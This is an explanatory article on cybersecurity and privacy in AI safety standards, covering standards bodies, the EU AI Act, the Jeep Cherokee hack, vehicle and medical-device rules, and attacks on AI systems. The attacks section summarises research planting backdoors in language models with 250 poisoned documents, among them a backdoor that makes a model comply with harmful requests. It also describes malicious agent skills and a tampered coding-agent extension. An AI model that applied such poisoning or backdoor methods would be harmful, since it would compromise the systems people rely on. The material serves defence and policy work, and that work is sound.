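# Cybersecurity and privacy in AI safety standards

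## What are AI safety standards, and what do security and privacy mean in them?

AI safety standards are agreed documents that set out what the makers and users of AI systems should do to keep those systems from harming people. An AI system here means a model together with the data, software, interfaces and connections through which people use it. A chatbot system, for example, includes the records the chatbot searches and the login page in front of it. Much of the work on AI safety concerns how a model behaves, but a system that behaves well in every test can still do harm if someone tampers with it, steals it or makes it reveal personal data. Standards bodies have therefore started to include cybersecurity and privacy in documents about AI, which brings together fields with different histories and different ideas of what counts as harm.

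### How a standard gains force

A standard is voluntary unless something outside it, such as a contract, makes it binding. Experts from more than 170 member countries agree on the texts of International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards by consensus, according to iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*. A hospital that buys software can write a security standard into the contract, and a supplier that ignores the standard is then in breach. Governments can do the same through procurement rules, so suppliers may have to meet a standard to sell to the state even if no law mentions it.

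Legislators also rely on standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Union has an approach dating from 1985 in which laws state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that recognised bodies write at the European Commission's request. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, follows this approach. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights) to address cybersecurity, and a standard is supposed to specify how.

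The Commission first sends the standards bodies a request. The request for the AI Act, adopted in May 2023, covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The bodies then draft the standards while Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission compares each published standard with the law and, if the two match, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a cited standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", so it is up to the authorities to disprove compliance.

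Article 40 of the Act, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a cybersecurity standard has a gap, the provider must prove the rest by other means. Documents that only give advice create no presumption, as the JRC points out. The committee drafting the AI Act standards is also preparing an overview of how they fit together, but following it creates no presumption either, according to the abstract of StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

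### Four kinds of standard

What compliance with a standard proves depends on what the standard regulates. A management-system standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, schedules audits and responds to failures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard of this kind for AI. A company can earn certification under it without an auditor testing or attacking any particular model. The European Commission has asked for a different standard to support the AI Act, saying that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management that the Act requires.

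A control catalogue lists safeguards, which security specialists call controls. These can be technical, such as encrypting a database, or organisational, such as cancelling a departing employee's access on their last day. ISO/IEC 27002 is a widely used example of a catalogue. Each organisation chooses controls from it based on its own risk assessment, so two firms can both follow ISO/IEC 27002 and end up with quite different protection.

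Product requirements apply to the system being sold. For example, the draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, and a provider would have to show that its system meets them.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It gives organisations a common vocabulary and a way to organise the work of finding and handling risks, but it has no pass mark or certificate.

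The choice among these affects assurance, the grounds for justified confidence that a system has the properties claimed for it. Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard or law, can provide assurance only about what the standard covers. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic model resists tampering learns a little from the vendor's management certificate, since a firm with no process for handling incidents will probably handle them badly, but it does not learn whether anyone has tested the model by trying to tamper with it. This is roughly why the JRC wanted standards for the AI Act to address the product as well as the organisation, which is the main focus of existing international documents.

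### Separate committees for AI and security

Two subcommittees that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) lead the international work. SC 27 handles information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. It dates from about 1990 and produced ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, and the catalogue ISO/IEC 27002. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee, counts 257 publications from SC 27 and more than 2,000 registered experts. SC 42 handles AI and, according to ISO, was created in 2017.

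SC 27 and SC 42 have mostly worked separately, although each can read the other's documents and SC 27 now includes AI security in its scope. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists joint working groups between SC 27 and the committees for biometrics and blockchain, but it lists only collaboration between SC 27 and SC 42, with no joint working group.

In Europe, the general standards body CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. JTC 21 writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act and handles security itself. Its cybersecurity group, Working Group 5, drafted prEN 18282. The EU recognises one other standards body, ETSI, which began in telecommunications and also works on security.

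Unlike all of these, NIST is a government agency. Its long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists testing, evaluation, and developing guidelines and standards as parts of its role. Recent US federal documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", because President Donald Trump ordered agencies on September 29, 2026 to use that name for whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

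### Safety, cybersecurity and privacy

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is the reference on safety for people who draft standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. "Safe" therefore never means free of all risk, although the guide notes that the public often understands it that way. For AI systems, safety means freedom from unacceptable harm to people, whatever the cause.

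Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency. Because the developer trained it almost entirely on adults, it underrates the signs of sepsis in infants, and a baby waits too long for treatment. This is a serious safety failure, even though nobody attacked the system, its access controls worked, and no data leaked.

Cybersecurity is the protection of a system and its data against people who try to misuse, alter, steal or disable them. It traditionally protects three properties:

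- confidentiality, which means that information stays secret from anyone without authorisation;
- integrity, which means that it stays unaltered;
- availability, which means that authorised people can use it when they need it.

At the hospital, an intruder who copies patient records compromises confidentiality. Someone who edits the training data so that the system ranks certain patients too low compromises integrity, and someone who takes the system offline compromises availability. The last two attacks also endanger patients, so they are both security and safety failures.

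Privacy is people's protection against improper collection, use, inference or disclosure of information about them, including by parties with authorised access. Suppose the hospital's software vendor, which has permission to process the records in order to run the system, also uses them to work out which patients are pregnant and sends those patients advertisements. This is a privacy harm because the vendor used the records for an improper purpose. However, it does not clearly breach confidentiality in the security sense. The definition in prEN 18282, which comes from SC 27's vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 27000, concerns disclosure to unauthorised parties, and the vendor was authorised to see the records.

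A single attack can breach both security and privacy. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given person's record was in its training data. If the model was trained on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, finding that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Other attacks breach only security. Stealing a copy of a model that contains no personal data harms the developer, and whether anyone else is harmed depends on what the thief does with it.

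Because of these differences, the fields also record different events as incidents. In prEN 18282, a cybersecurity incident is an event that compromises, or could compromise, confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "serious incident" under the AI Act is an incident or malfunction that leads to consequences such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The delay in treating the baby could therefore qualify only under the Act, while an attempted break-in that the hospital caught in time could qualify only under the draft standard.

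### Whose harm counts

SC 27 wrote its standards for organisations. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes the committee as giving organisations ways to protect their sensitive information and personal data. The risk an organisation manages this way is largely risk to itself. The JRC saw this as a problem for the AI Act. It wrote that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, and that managing that kind of risk is fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals.

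Two years later, the older view of risk as harm to an organization appeared in the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282. The draft defines cybersecurity risk for AI systems as potential "loss or disruption", a phrase from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A note under the definition, based on ISO/IEC 27000, ties the risk to threats that exploit weaknesses and "thereby cause harm to an organization". A few entries later, the draft repeats the AI Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which does not specify who is harmed.

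The Act's formula matches the one in Guide 51 almost word for word, but the two documents apply it to different harms. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The Act doesn't define harm, but its first article, on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, sets the aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights include the protection of personal data, according to a note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 1*. The vendor's list of pregnant patients therefore does the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent, even though it injures nobody in Guide 51's sense.

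The introduction to prEN 18282 acknowledges that attacks can harm safety, health or fundamental rights, and the risks the standard identifies are meant to feed into the wider risk management of the AI system. The standard is also a draft, and the note may not be in the final version. Still, it matters which sense of "risk" an assessor applies, and a document with two senses leaves the assessor some freedom to choose.

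An invented example shows how much the ranking of threats can depend on whose losses are counted. The vendor of the hospital's system faces two threats, each with a 2% chance of occurring in a year. A competitor could steal the model, which would cost the vendor €10 million in sales. Or someone could tamper with the training data so that the system underrates the urgency of one patient in a thousand, which the vendor expects would cost it €1 million in repairs and compensation. The vendor's expected loss is €200,000 a year from theft and €20,000 from tampering, so it spends most of its security budget on preventing theft. Counting harm to patients reverses the order. Theft by itself harms no patients, but if 50,000 people a year pass through the system, a year of undetected tampering would leave about 50 of them waiting too long.

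The difference also affects who may accept a risk. A firm can reasonably accept a threat to its own revenue, or insure against it, but it has no standing to accept a danger on behalf of patients who have never heard of it. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the values of society. A security requirement in a safety standard would have to do something similar, by setting a limit on the risk to people that does not depend on how much loss the provider is willing to accept.

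A firm's losses include some of the harm it does to others, through lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. A vendor that faces heavy liability for patient deaths, for example, will give tampering a higher priority. But liability works only where victims can notice an injury and trace it, and a person whose diagnosis leaks through membership inference may never find out. If so, the harm doesn't become a loss for the firm, and an assessment that counts only the firm's losses will rate it near zero.

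Even if the definition of risk put people first, a security standard would not cover every harm to them. prEN 18282 defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against malicious third parties, and CEN-CENELEC leave data governance, human oversight and the protection of fundamental rights to other requirements. For example, a provider could fully comply with the draft and still sell a system that fails to detect sepsis in infants.

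## Does AI safety depend on security and privacy being built in from the start?

Calling an AI system safe assumes that nobody has tampered with it, so in that sense safety depends on security. It is less obvious that security has to be built in from the start, since companies routinely fix flaws in released software. The history of cars, medical devices and industrial machinery, which went online before AI systems did, suggests that a few early decisions are very hard to undo but that much of the other security work can be done later.

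### Why a safety claim depends on security

A safety claim rests on tests of a particular system under the conditions its developer expected. For example, a vendor of triage software might run one version of its model on the records of 20,000 past patients and count the dangerous errors. An attacker can then change the system by altering the data it learns from, or change the conditions by hiding instructions in a referral letter the model reads. Either way, the test results no longer describe how the software behaves in the hospital. The vendor's claim therefore holds only if someone prevents tampering or accounts for it.

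Allowing for tampering means limiting the damage that a compromised system can do. If a nurse looks at every patient within 15 minutes, however the triage software ranks them, a baby with sepsis gets help even when the ranking is wrong. The rule also protects patients from errors that no attacker caused, and it works even if nobody knows how an attacker got in.

The argument is weaker for privacy. A leak of patient records doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the tests remain valid. But it harms the patients, so a safety claim has to cover leaks too.

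An invented case gives a feel for the numbers. Let p be the probability that an attacker has interfered with a given use of the system. Then:

P(harm) = P(harm without attack) × (1 − p) + P(harm under attack) × p

Suppose the chance of serious harm is one in a million when nobody interferes and one in ten when someone does, and that someone interferes in one use out of a thousand:

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000101

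This is about a hundred times the risk the vendor measured in its tests. Almost all of it comes from attacks, so making the model ten times safer in normal use would reduce the total by less than 1%. The vendor would have to reduce p to one in 100,000 to make the risk from attacks as low as the risk from normal use.

Nobody can look p up. Engineers can estimate how often a brake disc cracks from past failures, but this works less well for attacks, because attackers choose targets that offer a large gain for little effort and change methods when a defence stops them. For a particular system, p may be close to zero for years and then jump when someone publishes a working attack, so a quiet year is weak evidence about the next one.

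The chance of harm under attack is just as hard to measure with ordinary tests. If a model fails badly on one input in a million, a vendor that tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker can instead search for a failing input and, once they find it, use it every time.

Averages also can't show the danger of shared flaws. Suppose a million users each have a copy of the same system. If attackers compromise copies independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, about 1,000 users face an attack and about 100 are harmed. If instead there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone finds and exploits a flaw common to every copy, the expected number of victims is still 100, but usually nobody is harmed, and in the bad case 100,000 people are harmed at about the same time. Hospitals and regulators could cope with the first situation far better than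 with the second.

### The Jeep hack

Carmakers connected their vehicles to phone networks for years before anyone tested what a distant attacker could do with the connection. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, security researchers Valasek and Miller (2015) described how they took over parts of an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

The Jeep's radio was connected to the mobile network of the US carrier Sprint and to both of the car's internal networks, over which small computers exchange messages about functions such as brakes, steering and locks. A service that let programs inside the radio communicate also accepted outside connections without a password, and it included a command for running any code. Any device on Sprint's network could reach the service, so Valasek could connect from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St. Louis. The radio's main chip could not send messages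 to the brakes, but it could rewrite the software on a second chip that could.

From there the researchers could operate the door locks and the indicators. At low speeds they could also disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel, using diagnostic messages that most of the car's computers ignore above 5 to 10 miles per hour. The same open service gave the car's location to anyone who queried it, so one flaw threatened both the driver's safety and privacy.

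The researchers tampered with the Jeep partly through features that carmakers had added for comfort and safety. For example, the steering accepted commands over the network because the car could park itself. But the Jeep's engineers had also included checks that in effect allowed for some tampering, without preventing it. When the brake computer received forged messages alongside genuine ones that contradicted them, it switched off collision prevention instead of obeying the forged messages. A similar check applied to the steering, so the researchers first had to silence the genuine parking unit, which they could do only at low speed.

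Valasek and Miller scanned Sprint's network and estimated that the flaw also left between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles vulnerable. They warned that a self-spreading program could pass from car to car. Their estimate was too low, since Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, recalled 1.4 million vehicles in July 2015. Bloomberg (2015) called this the first formal safety campaign in response to a cybersecurity threat. It also reported that the company maintained no defect had been found and knew of no real attack. Yet the *ODI Resume* (2015) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the company's own recall report as concerning a "software security defect condition". NHTSA had no crashes or injuries on record.

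The repair is more relevant than the attack to the question of timing. The researchers had told Fiat Chrysler about the open service in October 2014 and about access over the mobile network in May 2015. Sprint then blocked that access on its network in July, on the 22nd according to NHTSA and the 24th according to Valasek and Miller, which removed the long-range danger without any work on the cars. Fixing the cars took much longer, because owners had to install an update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. In the first progress report, from October 2015, 38% of the recalled vehicles had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The figure reached 99% in July 2017.

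The late fix worked, and apparently nobody was hurt. But that was partly because researchers found the flaw before attackers did and because one phone company happened to control the route into the cars. The update also left the radio on the networks it shares with the brakes, since software can't change the car's layout.

### Security as a condition of sale

In 2020, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new types of vehicle. The current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a manufacturer to first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. This system covers how the manufacturer handles cyber risks from development through production until the last vehicle of the type goes off the road. The certificate is valid for up to three years.

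The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protection before approval. The approval authority checks the documents and also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. If the risk assessment, protection or testing is inadequate, the authority must refuse approval. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. The regulation's list of threats includes "superfluous internet ports left open", which was the Jeep's problem. Its definition of risk covers harm to individuals as well as to the organisation.

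For cars, lorries and trailers, the UNECE regulation let a manufacturer get a vehicle type approved before July 1, 2024 without having developed it under the certified system, if the manufacturer showed that doing so had been impossible and that it had considered cybersecurity adequately. Where a listed safeguard was not technically feasible, the manufacturer could substitute another. UNECE evidently accepted that some protections cannot be added to a design that already exists.

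UN Regulation 155 leaves most of the engineering to others. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on vehicle cybersecurity engineering, only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know. However, the UN's guide to interpreting the regulation also refers to the standard, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, and the security vendor VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* page describes it as widely used to meet the regulation. According to VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

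According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* page, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk. An AI vendor that builds on another company's model is in a similar position, because it answers to the hospital for the whole system even though the other company chose the training data.

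US law takes a similar approach to medical devices. Congress enacted section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). It covers "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software and can connect to the internet, and has applied to new submissions since March 29, 2023, according to the device software company BioT. To sell such a device, a manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for dealing with flaws found after sale, along with a list of the device's software components. When researchers find a flaw in common software, the manufacturer can check these lists to see which of its devices contain that software.

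The law places only limited requirements on early design. The FDA's compliance guidance encourages a secure development framework but does not mandate one, according to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA medical device cybersecurity updates* page. The guidance also changes often. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists versions from 2014, 2016, 2023, 2025 and 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the latest as a minor update that aligns the text with the FDA's new rule on quality management. When security is part of quality management, the people who control a device's design and production also have to deal with attacks on it. Although the guidance is not binding, Morgan Lewis warns that manufacturers with poor security may face claims under US fraud law.

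### What industrial control learned

Factories and power stations had to reconcile a longer tradition of safety engineering with security. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which concerns protective functions that depend on a control system working properly, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high. The IEC 62443 series of standards, which covers the security of industrial control systems, was developed separately. In May 2019 the IEC published a technical report on using them together, IEC TR 63069, according to IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019).

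The contents list in IEC (2020), a European edition of the report, shows about five pages on common terms that have different definitions before the guiding principles and the advice on "co-engineering", which gives some idea of the difficulty. The report also relies on the idea of a "security environment", roughly an area where the necessary security measures are in place and working. Safety engineers can then design their protective functions inside it.

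Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called this notion too strong and the accompanying risk analysis incomplete. The worry is reasonable. If engineers assume that the security environment holds, they set p in the calculation above to zero, and their safety argument has a single point of failure. A design that also limits the damage from an attacker who gets inside doesn't depend on that assumption.

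Attacks can also undermine safety indirectly. The scope of BSI's technical report *Safety of machinery* gives the example of an attack that affects a machine's availability and leads someone to bypass a safety function. This could happen if an attacker kept triggering the emergency stop and workers eventually disconnected it to get on with their jobs.

In the US, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) advises on securing equipment that monitors or controls physical processes while respecting that equipment's special needs for performance, reliability and safety. For instance, a controller that keeps a reactor cool cannot restart overnight to install an update, as an office computer can.

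NIST began revising the guide again in January 2026, partly because the threats had changed, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). In September it released a draft, SP 800-82r4, and took comments until November 30. According to the bulletin *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the draft gives more attention to who governs risk and to protecting the functions that manage a system. It also applies "zero trust" principles, under which a system checks every request for access, even from inside the network. This approach is closer to Ladkin's position than to one in which engineers take a security environment for granted.

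### Do late fixes really cost more?

Advocates of early security often claim, on poor evidence, that a flaw costs 10, 100 or even 1,000 times more to fix late than early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related works. Boehm's figures came from large systems that IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies built in the 1970s, and the underlying data are not available to check.

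Later sources often rest on weaker evidence. A table in a 2004 report on NASA projects presented nine rows of figures as the results of studies. Menzies and colleagues examined the table and found that only Boehm's row used real project data. Four rows were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and the row that reached a multiplier of 1,000 had no cited source.

The researchers then looked at 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time by the minute. This table shows the median number of minutes it took to resolve a defect, depending on when it arose and when the team removed it:

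| Defect arose in | Removed at first review | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences within these rows was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the data set was for errors from the planning stage, which took three times as long to fix in the first round of code tests as in an early review.

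This is good evidence against a universal law, but we can learn little from it about a flaw like the Jeep's. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and all of them used a method designed to catch problems early. The data also stop at delivery, so they leave out the work of getting a fix to customers, which was most of the effort in the Jeep's case. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may persist for the basic architecture of a complex system, where early mistakes may be too expensive to change.

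Finding a flaw late can also cause harm that doesn't show up in logs of programmers' hours. A programmer might need 13 minutes to correct a missing password check, whether before or after release. But if attackers find the flaw after release and before it is fixed, the delay harms the hospital's patients.

The multipliers are therefore a bad argument for building in all security from the start. A better argument is that some decisions need to be right early because they are hard to reverse, no matter what a programmer's time costs.

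### What is hard to reverse in an AI system

Training data are the clearest example. Deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The only sure way to do that is to train the model again without the file, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. The developer also has to know which file to leave out, which is difficult if nobody recorded where the data came from. This applies both to records that an attacker planted and to personal data that the developer should never have used. Deciding early which personal data not to collect, as European law on data protection by design encourages, avoids having to remove those data later.

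Permissions can be hard to change once people have built on them, even though an administrator can usually withdraw them with a few clicks. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent (a system that acts through tools) one account that can read records, send letters and book operations. Two years later, 30 departments depend on it. Splitting the account so that a malicious letter can't trigger a booking may mean redesigning all 30 workflows. The Jeep's radio was also a single component connected to everything, though its connections were physical.

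Logging is different because unrecorded information is lost immediately. If the agent's developer did not log which document led to which action, investigators cannot recreate that record after an incident, and the hospital may never learn which patients the attack affected. Regulation 155 requires vehicles to support this kind of investigation. But an AI system's logs can contain patients' most sensitive details, so the developer also has to decide early what to leave out and when to delete the rest.

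Releasing a model can be the hardest step to reverse. Once a company lets people download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can replace it for every customer on the same day.

Many other safeguards can be added later. On a hosted service, a developer can change the model's instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and each customer's usage limits within hours. These changes are more like Sprint closing the opening on its network than like the USB drives. AI systems may be easier to repair late than cars in this respect, provided the developer kept control of the service and can tell when a repair is needed.

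### The case for waiting

Delaying a system can also lead to deaths. Suppose the triage software would save 20 lives a year, and a full security review would take six months. Ten people would die during the review whom the software would have saved, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten deaths over the life of the system. For some products, a review won't prevent enough deaths to justify the delay.

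This is a serious objection to requiring everything to be finished before release, but a weaker one to doing the irreversible parts first. Deciding what the software may access and what it should log might take a few weeks. The hospital could then start using it, with a nurse checking every patient, while the vendor continues the review. The review would come late, but the people at risk would have some protection in the meantime.

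Cost is a related complaint, especially from small developers, and the data from Menzies and colleagues partly support it. The researchers concluded that processes for resolving issues sooner have no guaranteed return on investment. But they measured the return to the developer, which leaves out most of the harm to patients.

Another argument against building protections in from the start is that nobody yet knows what the threats will be. A company that carefully protected a chatbot in 2022 would have prepared for rude or dangerous answers, and those protections might do little to secure an agent that can send money. Standards that require today's defences could make companies keep paying for them after attackers have changed their methods.

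Regulators of cars and medical devices dealt with this by separating duties from details. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider a list of threats and "any other relevant risk", and to keep the assessment current. Section 524B has stayed in place while the FDA has revised its guidance. The recommendations in that guidance are non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, so they are easier to change. Uncertainty about threats is also a reason to include, from the start, logs that would reveal an unfamiliar attack and a quick way to install the fix.

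Finally, one could accept that safety depends on security and still want to keep the two apart. Security specialists know things that safety engineers don't, and a security team with its own managers can object more freely. Separate standards can also change at different speeds, and a safety standard revised once a decade would be a poor place for advice on new attacks. Industrial control has one family of standards for safety and another for security, with a report connecting them.

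Handling safety and security separately seems workable, but only if someone is responsible for how they connect. The Jeep's weakness lay in the connections between its radio, a phone network and its brakes, and each part probably looked acceptable to the people in charge of it. Security can be built in without a single team or document, as long as each safety claim states the security conditions it relies on and someone retests when those conditions change. For example, the triage vendor could state that its error rate applies to only one version of the model, and only while the hospital controls who can edit patient records. If an intruder got into those records, the hospital would know that it could no longer rely on the error rate.

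## How can a networked AI system be attacked?

People can attack an AI system at every stage, from the collection of its training data to its daily use. The triage software from the earlier examples learned from old patient records, builds on a general model that another company trained, runs on rented servers, and reads referral letters from strangers. A dishonest records clerk, a software publisher, a thief with a stolen password and the writer of a letter would each attack it differently. A vendor therefore needs a threat model before choosing defences, which is a statement of who might attack and with what access, knowledge and aims.

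### How NIST classifies attacks

NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI so that standards writers and security teams can use the same names for them. According to an OECD summary, the March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of how the model learns. The goal can be to violate availability, integrity or privacy.

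NIST's taxonomy covers altered inputs that cause errors, poisoned data and privacy attacks for predictive AI, which scores or sorts things. For generative AI, which produces text or images, it adds supply-chain attacks, hidden instructions, misuse and agent security. NIST lists agents and supply chains among the updates in the 2025 edition, along with an index for referring to each attack precisely. A hospital's contract could use the index to require tests against a particular attack rather than "AI attacks" in general.

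The categories don't always match the everyday meaning of their names. For example, Vassilev and colleagues count copying a model through its interface as a privacy attack, even though the copied model may contain no personal data.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves to change its behaviour. The attacker needs a way to get material into the data but doesn't need access to the developer's computers. A clerk who edits patient records could poison the triage software's data. Publishing a web page might be enough to poison a large language model, because developers train these models on huge amounts of public text.

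Poisoning can make a model less accurate overall or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally in tests without the trigger.

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) each. Half of the models, including all those of the two largest sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces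 of words) per parameter, so the larger models learned from far more text. The rest were smaller models trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text without it. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

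The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as one earlier study assumed, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. A standard that required developers to keep suspicious material below 0.1% would therefore allow more than 600 times as much as this attack used.

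In a second experiment, the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Complying with harmful requests is closer to a real safety failure than producing gibberish, but the attacker would need access to the developer's own training examples, perhaps by working for a contractor.

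The study is good evidence that more data doesn't dilute a small attack, but weaker evidence that someone could sabotage a commercial assistant by publishing 250 web pages. It didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, and it describes earlier findings on this as inconclusive. It also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

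Anthropic also notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Poisoned components

Most developers build on other people's work. They download a pre-trained model, then add software libraries, extensions and "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that prepare an agent for a task. An attacker can exploit this by publishing an attractive component or tampering with one that people already trust. A single upload can then affect thousands of systems. If the component is a model with a backdoor, the developers who download it can rarely inspect its training data.

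TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, describes attackers who cloned existing skills and only later added code that steals login details. The security firm Zenity Labs found that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be much lower, since a download doesn't mean the malicious code ran. Because the attackers add the code later, a company that reviews a skill only once, before installing it, will find nothing wrong.

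Attackers can also tamper with a component before it reaches the customer. On October 29, 2026, an altered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection that could give an outsider access, as Arghire reported in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's own channels were unaffected.

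### Altered inputs that cause errors

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input, without changing the model, so that the model produces a wrong output. The attacker needs to control the input and learn which changes work, either by studying a copy of the model or by observing the target model's answers to many attempts. For example, a fraudster might alter a document so that a fraud detector accepts it, or someone might alter a medical scan so that the model misses a tumour.

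Simple arithmetic shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a very simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.1. The deliberate change moves it a hundred times as far, although a doctor might see no difference between the two scans. Real image models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond similarly to small changes.

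### Copying a model through its interface

Model extraction uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. The attacker needs only the same query access as a customer and enough money to send many queries.

For the simplest models, the attacker can solve for the exact parameters. For example, a risk score that is a weighted sum of 20 measurements plus a constant has 21 unknown numbers, and the answers to 21 well-chosen questions give 21 equations that determine them. Large models have far too many parameters for this, so the attacker instead trains a new model to imitate the answers. The copy may be rough but can still be good enough to sell.

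Copying an AI system does not change the original, so its users may notice no difference. The developer bears the direct loss, but an attacker can also use the copy to practise evasion without sending the real system thousands of suspicious inputs. Breaking into the developer's servers and stealing the weights is more serious because it gives the attacker an exact copy.

### Prompt injection

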